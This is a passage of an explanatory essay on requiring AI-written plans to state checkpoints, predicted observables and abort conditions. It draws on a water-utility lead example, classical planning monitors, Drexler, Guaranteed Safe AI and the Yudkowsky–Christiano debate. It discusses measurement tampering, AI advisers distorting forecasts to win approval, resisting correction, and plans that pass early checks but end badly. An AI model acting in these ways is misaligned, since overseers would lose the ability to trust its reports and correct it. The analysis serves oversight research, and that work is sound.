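# Requiring AI-generated plans to state checkpoints, observables and abort conditions

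## What a plan with checkpoints, observables and abort conditions contains

People now ask AI systems to write plans for things like a clinical trial, a software migration or a change to a city's water supply, and then decide whether to carry them out. If a plan relies on knowledge that the person approving it lacks, that person can read every line and still not know whether it will work.

The proposed rule would require the AI system to divide its plan into stages. For each stage, the system must state in advance what somebody should measure at the end, which readings to expect and which readings stop the plan. A person who can't judge the whole plan can then approve one stage, look at the measurements and decide again. It is unclear whether this amounts to real review, and how far a system could exploit the freedom to pick the measurements used to judge it.

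Various writers have proposed parts of this rule, but nobody seems to have proposed all of it at once. Chip designers and robot researchers were already working with versions of these parts in the 1970s, and their experience is a fairly good guide to which of their ideas carry over to the rule.

### One row of a plan

Suppose a city has old pipes that contain lead. Water utilities treat the water so that less lead leaches out, which is called corrosion control (Michigan Public, *New federal lead action level set to impact Michigan drinking water systems*, 2026). An AI system studies the city's water and proposes replacing the current treatment, and the city's water board must decide whether to approve the change.

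The *planner* is the AI system that writes the plan, whether or not it also carries it out. The *reviewer* is the board, which approves the plan and decides at each stage whether to continue. One row of the plan might look like this, with all numbers invented.

| Milestone | Observable | Predicted range | Abort condition | Abort action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the network switched to the new treatment by week 4 | Lead at 50 sampled taps (90th percentile) | 3 to 6 parts per billion | 90th percentile above 8 parts per billion | Return to the old treatment |

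Further rows would cover, say, 30% and 100% of the network. The invented threshold of 8 parts per billion is stricter than the real US "action level" of 15, above which a utility has to notify its customers and take steps against the lead. Michigan Public reports that the US level drops to 10 by November 2027, and that Michigan set its own at 12 in 2025. The federal change is part of a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised in October 2024, according to the California State Water Board's *California Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*.

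The end of week 4 is a *checkpoint*, a stated point in the plan at which somebody compares named measurements with their predicted values. The milestone only determines when the checkpoint takes place. It describes the utility's work on the network, which could be finished on schedule while the water got worse.

An *observable* is a quantity that people can measure during execution and that the plan makes a prediction about. Water temperature at the same 50 taps is just as easy to measure, but it isn't an observable if the plan doesn't predict it, because a strange reading then can't count against the plan. The *predicted range* is the range of values to expect if the plan is going well. An *abort condition* is a rule, written before execution, for which measurements stop the plan. Writing it beforehand matters because after a bad reading, money will have been spent, reputations will be at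 stake, and somebody will have a reason to dismiss the reading. The *abort action* is what the utility does once the abort condition is met.

Small choices within a row affect which failures the plan catches. With 50 taps, the 90th percentile is the 45th reading from the bottom, so at least six taps must exceed 8 parts per billion before the plan stops. Five households could have water at 80 parts per billion without triggering the abort condition. A different planner might have used the maximum or the average, each of which would miss a different kind of failure. The board can't tell from the neatness of the row whether the planner chose the right statistic.

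The row also omits three things. Suppose a mineral crust inside the old pipes holds the lead in place, and the new treatment slowly dissolves the crust. The crust is a *hidden state*, something that affects the outcome but that no chosen observable measures directly. Lead at the taps could still measure 4 parts per billion in week 4 while the crust thins. The time between something going wrong and an observable leaving its predicted range is the *detection delay*. There may also be a *point of no return*, after which no abort action can prevent the harm, because going back to the old chemical wouldn't restore the crust. If the alarm comes after that point, the exact threshold hardly matters.

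If the planner picked the 50 taps, they are a *self-chosen check*, meaning one selected by the system whose work it is supposed to judge. If the city's health department picked them, and preferably took the samples too, they are an *independent check*. The difference matters because of *measurement tampering*, which means making measurements look good without bringing about the outcome they stand for. For example, running each tap for ten minutes before filling the sample bottle might have this effect.

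### What happens at the checkpoint

*Execution monitoring* means comparing a plan's predictions with events while the plan is under way. In the water plan, the planner writes down the predicted range of 3 to 6 before anyone opens a valve. The utility then switches 10% of the network, and in week 4 someone sends tap samples to a laboratory. The board compares the result with the prediction, then continues, revises or stops the plan.

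If the 90th percentile is 5, the utility moves to the next row of the plan. If it is 9, the abort condition applies and the utility returns to the old treatment. The board does not need to vote, because it made that decision when it approved the plan.

A result of 7 is harder to act on because it is above the predicted range but below the abort threshold, and the row has no instruction for it. The board might hold the network at 10% for another month, order more samples or send the plan back for revision. Each of these requires some idea of why the reading is high, and the board was already short of that kind of judgement.

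A careful board would treat a result of 1 as a failed prediction, even though it looks like good news. The planner didn't predict it, so either its model of the pipes is wrong or something has happened to the samples.

The United States has also long regulated lead in water by measuring it against a threshold and responding when readings cross it, with mixed results at best. The EPA is now defending in court a requirement that most cities replace their lead pipes within ten years. AP's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reports that the requirement rests on a finding that older rules, which relied on chemical treatment and monitoring, "failed to prevent system-wide lead contamination and widespread adverse health effects." The agency is arguing for its own regulation, and people, not AI, devised the treatments. Still, this case from the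 same field as the example suggests that a monitoring scheme can be in force for many years without preventing the harm it was meant to stop.

### Building things so that faults show

The idea of designing something so that outsiders can see its faults comes from engineering, and it is most developed in computer chips. A complex chip has internal connection points that no test probe can reach, so a fault inside can go undetected. Designers therefore change the chip to make it easier to test. IEEE's *Design for testability* describes this discipline, which became systematic in the 1970s, and the two properties that determine whether a tester can detect a fault. *Controllability* is the ability to set internal points to known states, and *observability* is the ability to read their values. (Control theory has a stricter, mathematical definition of observability.) Software engineers use the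 same two terms. In Binder's definitions, which TU Delft teaches, observability is about how much work it takes to verify a system's response to a test.

The standard technique is the scan chain, in which designers wire the chip's flip-flops, the small circuits that hold its state, into one long series. In test mode, the tester shifts a chosen state in at one end, lets the chip run for one clock tick, then shifts the new state out and compares it with an expected pattern. This is the same procedure as the water board's, with an interval of a few billionths of a second instead of four weeks.

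Observability requires extra hardware in a chip and extra time in a plan. In a 10,000-gate example from NASA's guide to designing chips for space, boundary scan, the version that covers a chip's pins, needs 868 gates, an overhead of roughly 8 percent. If the utility switches a tenth of the network and then waits, the other nine tenths stay on the old treatment, which is a real loss if the new one is better. The utility also has to sample the taps before the switch, or nobody will be able to tell whether a reading of 5 in week 4 is an improvement. IEEE notes that engineers who plan for testability early produce systems that cost less to verify. The same is probably true of plans, since a utility that has switched the entire city at once can no longer compare districts that have the new treatment with districts that don't.

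The NASA guide clearly describes a limit to the analogy. It concentrates on "stuck-at" tests, which detect points that a manufacturing defect has permanently fixed at one or zero. Such a test can confirm that a counter has eight registers wired as the schematic shows, but not that the schematic describes a counter that overflows when it should. Engineers need separate functional tests for that, which software could not generate automatically when the guide was written.

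Similarly, in the water plan, a reading inside the range shows that events have gone as the planner predicted, but not that the plan will lead to safe water. The chip tester is also in a much better position than the board. Scan design aims to make all or nearly all of a circuit's internal state observable, and the expected pattern comes from a design that engineers can read. The board has readings from 50 taps and a range that came from the planner's own model.

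### Execution monitoring in classical AI planning

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute arrived at the same procedure because the world repeatedly differed from their robot's map. The robot was a battery-powered vehicle that pushed boxes from room to room. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the program that wrote its plans. The program works with a list of statements about the world ("the robot is in room 1") and a description of each available action, which gives the action's preconditions and the statements it makes true or false. To plan, the program searches for a sequence of actions after which it can prove that the goal holds.

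A separate program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gave the reasons for having such a program: actions may not accomplish what they should, sensor data may be inaccurate, and mechanical tolerances add further errors. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, another paper connected with the Stanford work, argues that a robot that can't fully model its surroundings in software has to monitor its plan's progress.

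Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, wrote that PLANEX must be able to determine at every step whether the plan has produced the expected results so far, which part still has to run to finish the task, and whether that part can run in the current state of the world. A water board in week 4 would benefit from checking the same three things.

To answer them, the program has to know which facts matter, since the robot's model contained a great many and any one plan depended on only a few. Fikes's solution was to compute a *kernel* for each point in the plan, meaning the set of statements that must hold there if the remaining steps are to succeed. The computation runs backwards from the goal. The final kernel contains the statements that STRIPS used to prove the goal. For each earlier step *i*,

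*K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − *A*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ is the set of statements that proved the preconditions of step *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the set of statements that step *i* makes true. In words: before a step, you need whatever that step needs, plus whatever the later steps need and this one won't supply.

In a small example from Fikes and his colleagues, a robot in room 1 has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back through it. Just before the push, the kernel requires that the robot and the box are both in room 2, that the door connects the two rooms, and that the object being pushed is a box. The kernel before the first step is the same, except that the robot has to be in room 1. The model also records a third room with its own door, but that room appears in no kernel because no step depends on it. The 1972 paper stores all the kernels of a plan in one "triangle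 table", whose columns show which action supplies each fact and whose rows show which later action needs it, so a reader can see why each step is in the plan.

PLANEX checks the kernels starting from the goal. If the goal kernel holds, the task is done. Otherwise, the program finds the latest kernel that holds and executes the step that follows it. If no kernel holds, it calls for a new plan. Fikes traced an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a map with three errors: one box is in the wrong place, another is missing, and a closed door is marked as open. The robot bumps into the box missing from the map, photographs it and tries again. It discovers that two of the boxes are already together and skips the step of pushing them together. When it reaches the closed door, no kernel holds any longer, so it plans a new route through two other doors.

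If a kernel's statements are true of the robot's surroundings and actions have their described effects, the remaining steps are guaranteed to run and complete the task. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing at first. PLANEX tests the kernels against the robot's map, so it didn't detect the closed door until the robot stood in front of it. The action descriptions are assumptions, and the program can discover that one is false only after an action fails to have the described effect. In the water plan, the corresponding assumption is the planner's model of how the new chemical affects old pipes.

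PLANEX also differs from the proposed rule in how it handles surprises. Fikes and colleagues admit to "a rather optimistic bias" in the program, which skips ahead if the robot is unexpectedly close to the goal. It also has no way to hand the decision to a person. That is fine for a robot moving boxes, but a water board that got the surprising reading of 1 would be unwise to skip to full deployment.

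Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, later extended monitoring and replanning in a system that received new information as ready-made logical statements. Something else had to turn raw readings into a statement like "the door is closed", just as somebody has to turn 50 laboratory results into "the treatment is working".

The closest equivalent to an abort action is in the CFOR planner, a system for settings in which actions take time and the world may change unexpectedly. *Details of the CFOR Planner* (Gratch, 2002) treats the plan as a set of predictions about the future state of the world. The program keeps an up-to-date description of what it perceives and flags any fact that appears or disappears when no current task predicts that change. It counts a task as finished only after observing all its effects, which is a stricter standard than a milestone like "10%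 switched".

CFOR marks a task as failed in two steps. First, a detector specific to the task signals that it is failing. The planner can then send a command to abort the task and put the executing system into a coherent state, and the task counts as failed only after a further signal. People must write a suitable failure detector for each kind of task. Gratch also sketches a more general abort condition, under which a task fails as soon as some condition that should hold throughout it stops holding, but the system's notation didn't yet support this.

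In all these systems, a program monitors the plan. Austin Tate's work at Edinburgh also considers the people responsible for it. His *Intelligible AI Planning* argues that black-box solutions are unacceptable in many situations, and proposes that people and planners share one representation of the plan, a set of explicit constraints that either can inspect and change. His *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* lists features that make planning intelligible to those people. These include procedures in chunks of typically five to eight actions, a rationale embedded in the plan, and monitoring for deviations that call for replanning, often before the problem becomes serious.

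### Why checking beforehand and checking along the way are different tasks

A reviewer who examines the water plan before execution is assessing an argument that lead at the tap should stay low, given these pipes and this chemical. The reviewer can look for a missing step or a doubtful assumption, and a fault found at this stage takes little effort to fix. In week 4 the reviewer has actual readings, which provide evidence that no argument could. But by then a tenth of the city is already drinking the water, and the readings cover only what has happened so far.

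A plan can pass either check and fail the other. The robot's plan was provably correct given the map, but the door was closed. Conversely, a plan with a fatal flaw that takes effect in week 30 could match every prediction through week 29.

In STRIPS, both checks relied on the same proof. The proof that justified the plan also generated the list of facts to watch, so the list was complete as far as the proof went, and anyone who could follow the proof could see why each fact was on it. A superhuman planner, as the term is used here, writes better plans than its reviewers could, for reasons they cannot reconstruct even with time and good will. The board then has no proof to tell it what to measure. It has to trust the planner that lead at the tap is the right thing to watch and that nothing important is happening inside the pipes.

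If a human consultant had written the plan, the board's own chemist could ask why the range is 3 to 6 and not 4 to 10, redo the calculation, and catch a bad range before the work began. The chemist can ask a superhuman planner the same question, and may well get a fluent answer, but can't tell whether it is right. A reading of 5 in week 4 would show that the planner predicted correctly for the first tenth of the network. The board still wouldn't know why the prediction came true, so it would have little basis for deciding whether the prediction will hold in the other nine tenths, where the pipes may be older.

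## The case that checkpoints let people review plans they could not judge whole

Supporters of the rule would answer that the board only needs to know whether the prediction came true, not why. Any member can check this by comparing a laboratory result with a range written down four weeks earlier, even if the planner knows far more chemistry than they do.

This bare form of the argument is a reconstruction. Several published proposals seem to depend on it, but they put more emphasis on other things, such as competition between AI systems or mathematical proof, and none calls for the whole rule.

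### One large judgement or several small ones

If the board has to accept or reject the water plan whole, either choice risks the entire city's water on a claim about pipe chemistry that the board can't assess, because the existing treatment may be the worse one. Under the rule, the board's first decision covers only a tenth of the network for four weeks, after which the board hopes the utility can switch back. To make that decision, the board has to judge whether the city could cope with a mistake in that tenth. That depends on things a water board does know about, such as how many young children live there and how quickly the utility could hand out bottled water.

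The board also gets evidence about the planner, because one with a bad model of the pipes would often miss a predicted range of 3 to 6 parts per billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner that understands the pipes has a 90% chance of hitting the range and one that doesn't has a 30% chance. A hit then triples the odds that the planner understands the pipes, and four hits in a row multiply them by 81, provided each stage tests something new. Four readings from the same row of modern houses provide little more evidence than one.

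A range of 0 to 50 would be worthless, because both planners would hit it. So the reviewer still needs enough expertise to judge how surprising a hit would be, even though the argument was meant to remove the need for expertise. That is much less than the board would need to judge the plan. Sceptics reply that a run of hits may show only that a planner is good at predicting early readings.

### Drexler on planning as a service

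In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at the University of Oxford, described in detail how people could stay in charge of planners more capable than themselves. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, with no need for a single agent that pursues its own goals. Planning is one of these services. In his main example, engineering design, AI systems discuss with a client what to build, turn the answer into a technical specification, generate candidate designs, and score them in simulation. People choose among the results, and monitoring continues after deployment to catch failures nobody anticipated.

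Drexler comes closest to the supporters' argument when he suggests that AI systems could describe medical research proposals in terms of their anticipated consequences for people, which would let people oversee complex research plans. A hospital's ethics committee may not follow the biology behind a new drug, but it can judge a statement that two in a hundred patients will probably lose some hearing. A row of the water plan provides a similar translation for the board, which understands lead at the tap but not the solubility of pipe scale.

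The translation is useful only if the planner has no reason to distort it. Drexler describes two ways to optimise an AI adviser. If developers optimise it to bring about good results, it also benefits from getting its advice accepted, and he expects it to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to that end. Developers can instead optimise it for good results *on condition that* the client follows the advice. The adviser then maximises the expected value E[*U* | *a*], where *U* is the value of the outcome and *a* is the recommended action. This quantity doesn't depend on how likely the client is to choose *a*, so the adviser gains nothing from an overly optimistic forecast. Drexler isn't confident that developers will choose the second way, because competition for customers may favour advice that customers find appealing.

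Checkpoints could expose forecasts made to win approval. If a planner promises 3 parts per billion and the taps measure 9 in week 4, reviewers can hold the forecast against it then. Without the checkpoint, that might take years.

Drexler also addresses the worry that human decisions will be too slow. He grants that speed favours handing control to AI in missile guidance or financial trading. But strategic plans run for months or years, so people have time to choose among options, and a slowly chosen strategy can still include very fast responses. His example is US nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades and which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. People can likewise deliberate over an abort condition beforehand and have it apply as soon as it is met. Drexler's 2019 report asks for projected consequences and monitoring, but not for milestones or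 written abort conditions.

### Competing planners and bounded tasks

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) turned these ideas into a division of roles. Several AI models propose plans for the same goal, and other models criticise and compare the proposals to help people choose one. Separate systems then carry out the tasks, each with a schedule and a budget, and the plan is revised in response to independent monitoring. Drexler had in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already separate planning, execution and auditing.

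Drexler says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles, so the arrangement doesn't depend on keeping the planner weak. Having alternatives protects the reviewer, who loses little by rejecting one plan when others are available. He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection."

Competition between planners could help the rule more than Drexler claims. Suppose a second planner examines the water plan and predicts a reading of 9 in week 4, because its model of the pipes includes a crust and the first planner's doesn't. The board then has two forecasts that can't both be right, and a laboratory test will show it which planner to believe. The board still doesn't understand either model, but it has learned which measurement the planners disagree about, which is probably a better guide to what to measure than any list from a planner working alone. If both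 planners learned their chemistry from the same sources, though, they may share a mistake and agree on the wrong number.

One reader of Drexler's post pointed out that a system made of mostly well-behaved parts can still behave badly as a whole, for instance because all the parts are under strong pressure to obtain a larger budget. Another reader, who was defending the proposal, guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. That much extra hardware may be easier to justify for managing a city's water supply than for booking a hotel.

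Drexler restated the model in his essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he cites the way human institutions run large projects. No single person understands everything, he writes, and yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon. But at a space agency somebody understands each valve and each line of code, and those people can question one another. A superhuman planner's work might have parts that nobody understands. The comparison therefore supports splitting a review among people who each know something about the plan more than it supports a review by people who know only whether the readings fell within range.

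The essay also discusses *corrigibility*, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. The traditional worry is that a system with a goal will resist being stopped, because it can't reach the goal once stopped. Drexler argues that "the corrigibility problem doesn't arise when plans include plans for revising plans." The water plan, for instance, already includes a return to the old treatment after a bad reading, so a system that carries out the plan also carries out the return and has no reason to resist it.

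That seems right for a system whose only aim is to complete its assignment. It doesn't help with a system that has further aims, because returning to the old treatment could still obstruct them. Drexler accepts that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect themselves, but holds that developers can get high capability without building such systems. The claim therefore depends on how developers build the planner, and a reviewer can't confirm it by checking that the plan has a paragraph about revisions.

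Neither version of the model includes predicted observations or a stopping rule. Both use small tasks with limits on time and money, which are somewhat like milestones, and both rely on monitoring to show when a plan needs to change. A board that followed Drexler closely would look at the water in week 4, but nobody would have committed beforehand to what counts as a bad result.

### A separate source of predictions

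Under the proposed rule, the planner supplies both the plan and the ranges. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) separates these two jobs. Its framework includes a *world model*, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then uses the world model to check the AI system or its output against the specification, and produces a guarantee that others can audit. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

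For the water plan, the world model might be a set of equations for how treated water acts on lead pipes. The specification might require that the chance of any district exceeding 15 parts per billion of lead in the next ten years stay below one in a thousand. Tap samples don't reveal the mineral crust, but the specification can still refer to it if the model represents it. The board and its critics would argue about the equations and the one-in-a-thousand limit, and they could reuse both for the next plan.

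Dalrymple and colleagues compare a formal proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. A few hundred lines of code written by people can check the proof, so somebody who trusts those lines doesn't have to understand the proof or the AI system that produced it. Supporters of checkpoints make a similar argument, but a correct proof settles its question completely if the world model is accurate, whereas four weeks of tap samples settle very little about year ten.

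The world model may be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking its predictions against observations during operation. If the two conflict, a trustworthy backup takes control from the main AI system. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's surroundings still hold, and a backup is needed because simply switching the car off at speed would be dangerous. The backup only has to satisfy a smaller core of safety requirements, under weaker assumptions about the world.

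They also suggest that operators could approve a system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or move to a safe mode unless somebody had successfully verified it again. This would settle what to do about the awkward reading of 7 in the water plan, because the utility would return to the old treatment unless somebody made a successful case for continuing.

A formula in the same paper, which its authors use to show how doubts about the model carry over into the guarantee, also shows why the length of the period matters. Suppose that the world model goes wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps. A plan that is provably safe according to the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

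(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 1%, this is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Splitting the hundred steps into ten approvals doesn't improve the total by itself. It helps only if somebody notices at the end of a period that the model has gone wrong, because the plan will then have run on a bad model for at most ten steps.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous, complicated plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. The first reply shows that a superhuman planner could have an accurate model, but not that people could audit one. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict, particularly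 in modelling human behaviour. The model may omit what only the planner knows if the city's experts can check every equation, but if they can't, the board is again trusting something it doesn't understand, though a different system may at least have built the model.

This proposal comes closest to the rule. Predictions are essential to it, but they come from the world model. The handover serves as a stopping rule and the expiry date as a checkpoint. The authors recommend adding both for deployment, but a system could meet their definition of "guaranteed safe" without either.

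### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple (known as davidad) proposed a related Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, later drew up a roadmap for building a small version. It divides a collective decision into listing the options, modelling their consequences, finding out what the people affected want, and bargaining over the result. The world model can start as just a council of experts who write down what they expect to happen under each policy.

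The roadmap also describes *receding-horizon planning*, in which a system works out the best policy for the entire period, knowing it will replan at every decision point. Turan and colleagues suggest it for uses such as quarterly planning and regular funding rounds. The water board would be doing something similar if the planner revised the later rows whenever new readings came in. The board would then have regular decision points and forecasts but no reading that would stop the plan, so the planner could respond to a failed forecast by producing a new one every quarter, indefinitely.

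Davidad went on to lead *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme to develop this approach at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its work included a shared platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. The programme also planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the approach needs, but ARIA called off the selection shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon by default as frontier models improved.

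Davidad has since handed the programme over to Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann explains how the thinking behind it has changed since early 2024. ARIA describes the new phase as a shift towards application, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. These projects could show that people can rely on machine-made proofs they don't understand, which would strengthen part of the supporters' case. They will provide less evidence about plans like the water board's, because a program's behaviour follows from its code more closely than the behaviour of a city's water follows from any set of equations. Software engineers can therefore settle more before anything runs.

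### What people already approve

Operators of a particle accelerator in California have started to review AI-written plans before they run. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes software that turns a plain-language request into a complete sequence of steps and can show it to the operator for approval. The operator can edit or reject individual steps. Many other AI agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one. Hellert and colleagues argue that this leaves few natural points for a person to intervene before an agent does something costly or irreversible.

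In a reported run at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, someone asked Osprey how the size of the electron beam changed as certain magnets moved apart and back together. Osprey found the relevant controls among more than 10,000 channels, used three days of past data to find how far the magnets had moved, and wrote a script to sample 30 positions across that range, waiting five seconds at each before taking five measurements. An expert would have needed a couple of hours to prepare this. Operators can switch plan review on and off, but every step that controls the machine requires a person's approval.

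The beam size stayed stable, which Hellert and colleagues take as confirmation that the machine was behaving correctly. The request specified what to measure and how often, so the plan had observables in the everyday sense. But it didn't require a prediction of the beam size or a value at which the sweep should stop. (Osprey does have "checkpoints", but these are saved states that let the software resume after a pause.) The physicists could supply the missing standard themselves because they already knew what a healthy beam looks like. The example therefore shows that a working facility can practically review a whole plan before execution when the reviewers could have written it themselves in an afternoon. Hellert and colleagues don't report how often operators found a mistake.

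Commercial AI agents work for people with much less expertise, and their developers have added human decisions at set points because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that the user can change the details of an action. Some organisations also relax these requirements as an agent builds a record of reliable work, much as the water board gains confidence with each successful forecast.

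In these products, the kind of action that comes next determines whether the agent pauses. An agent running the water plan would ask for permission before opening the valves. Under the proposed rule, the more informative pause comes four weeks later, when reviewers can compare results with a prediction.

The table sets out which parts of the rule each approach includes.

| Approach | Milestones | Predicted observations | Stopping rules |
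|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's AI services | None | Projected costs, benefits and risks of each option | None |
| Drexler's open agency model | Small tasks with time limits and budgets | None | None; monitoring leads to revision |
| *Framework for a Hypercapable World* | Small tasks with time limits and budgets | None | None; the plan provides for its own revision |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Optional expiry of approval | Required, from the world model | Optional handover to a backup |
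| Turan and colleagues | Regular decision points | Expert forecasts for each policy | None |
| Hellert and colleagues | Steps that operators can inspect before the run | None | None tied to a reading; operators can reject steps |
| Approval points in commercial agents | Pauses before consequential actions | None | None tied to a reading; users can refuse |

Supporters can make their case without claiming that the full combination would catch every bad plan. The board has to do something about its lead pipes, and if it can only accept or reject the plan whole, it will learn nothing until it has chosen. If the new treatment has a flaw that shows up in year ten, approving it in stages will leave the board about where approving it all at once would have. The exception is a board that would have rejected the whole plan but went ahead because of good readings in week 4.

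## The case that checkpoints leave a superhuman plan unreviewable

Sceptics would worry about that board in particular. They think a very capable planner could devise a plan that gives good readings in week 4 but ends badly, so the rule might mainly give nervous reviewers the confidence to go ahead.

The best-known sceptics argued against the broader idea that people can check what AI systems propose, and they were writing about systems far more powerful than one that advises a water utility. None of them was discussing the rule.

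### Yudkowsky on plans that people can't check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the bleakest version of the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It lists his reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, will kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods.

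Several items on the list concern review. A planner that is smarter than its reviewers in some field will consider options they would never think of, and its plan has to work in a world they only partly understand. The planner is useful because it has discovered something they don't know, even if only that a certain sequence of actions leads to a certain result. Because they lack that knowledge, they can't work out everything else the actions will do. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI system's plan before it runs, the system must be much weaker than people in that field.

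This seems to force the water board to choose between a planner it can check and one worth consulting. But the argument is about understanding *all* the effects of a plan, and the board could manage with knowing only that a mistake in a tenth of the network would be survivable. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the board can't know even that if the plan relies on chemistry nobody else has discovered.

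He compares such plans to an air conditioner. A thirteenth-century reviewer shown the design wouldn't see why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. A supporter of checkpoints could reply that the reviewer can still test whether the machine cools the room by holding a hand in front of the vent. But for decades air conditioners used gases that damage the ozone layer, and the reviewer would not have thought to measure that.

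Yudkowsky makes the related point that nobody knows a rule for interpreting a webcam that guarantees the world is safe whenever the picture looks right. Tap readings have the same limitation, as in the dissolving crust example. They can still be useful, because some readings are much more common when things are going well. But Yudkowsky worries that a powerful system optimising for the right readings would find unsafe situations that also produce them.

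He attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. People usually solve hard problems by failing several times, and they can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. Checkpoints are an attempt to create retries, so they help only with mistakes that people survive.

*Safe plan identification and verification*, on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, sets out what a successful review requires. People must give the AI system enough information to recognise outcomes that complete the task, and to find an acceptable route to one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable. A row about lead doesn't meet this standard for side effects. If the new treatment also feeds bacteria in the pipes, the board will find out only if somebody thought to add a row for bacteria. The board also gets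 its best evidence after the utility has opened the valves, whereas Arbital's user knows beforehand that the plan is safe.

### An earlier dispute about AI that only displays plans

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2012 with Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to you. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* quotes Karnofsky's sketch of how such a tool might work. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it by what the user wants and picks the best action. It then breaks that action into parts and displays predictions "for different times and conditional on different parameters." These predictions are close to the predicted ranges in the water plan, but the sketch has no abort condition.

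Yudkowsky's first objection was that no program can go through all possible actions. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20. On harder problems, a planner has to accept a good plan that its search methods happen to find. The plan the user sees therefore depends on the details of those methods as well as on the user's goals.

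He also thought the display would be harder to build than it sounds. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and people couldn't verify on their own even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. Checkpoints would help, because a laboratory can make the protein and examine its shape before anyone gives it to a patient. But the right shape wouldn't show whether the protein cures cancer or what else it does in the body.

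Yudkowsky expected the obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, to go wrong too. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks an AI system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and is told that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Forecasts can change what their readers do, so a planner that developers reward for accurate forecasts might favour self-fulfilling ones.

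A later commenter, Eli, sketches a planner that generates hundreds or even millions of plans, ranks them using a model of what people like, and lets users watch simulations of the best ones over any timescale. Eli concedes that the design fails if the AI system is working against its users, and suggests preferring reversible plans because people may overlook something terrible in a plan that seems good. The water board follows this advice about reversibility when it starts with a tenth of the network.

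### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that people can check far more than he allows. Christiano argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without coming up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains their observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Someone who can run experiments on a computer chip can tell whether it works well without knowing how to build one.

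In most of these examples, evaluators do more than read. Christiano notes that a machine-learning paper often contains too little data to judge, which independent replication can fix, and that software is easier to check if you can use it and its author has written good tests. His examples therefore support a week-4 measurement better than they support approving the water plan on paper. But a chip buyer can run thousands of tests before relying on a chip, and the city can't do the same with its plan because it has only one set of pipes.

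Christiano accepts that someone could design a useless chip to look useful. He thinks this would be much harder than making a useful chip, and that people could recognise a sound argument against the fake more easily than anyone could design the fake. One reader raised Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which contained an honest mistake that mathematicians missed for eleven years. Such a delay is tolerable in mathematics, but if a flaw in the city's water plan went unnoticed for that long, people would be drinking the water throughout.

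### Wentworth on knowing what to check

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks that people draw too much comfort from the idea of NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth points out that this shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

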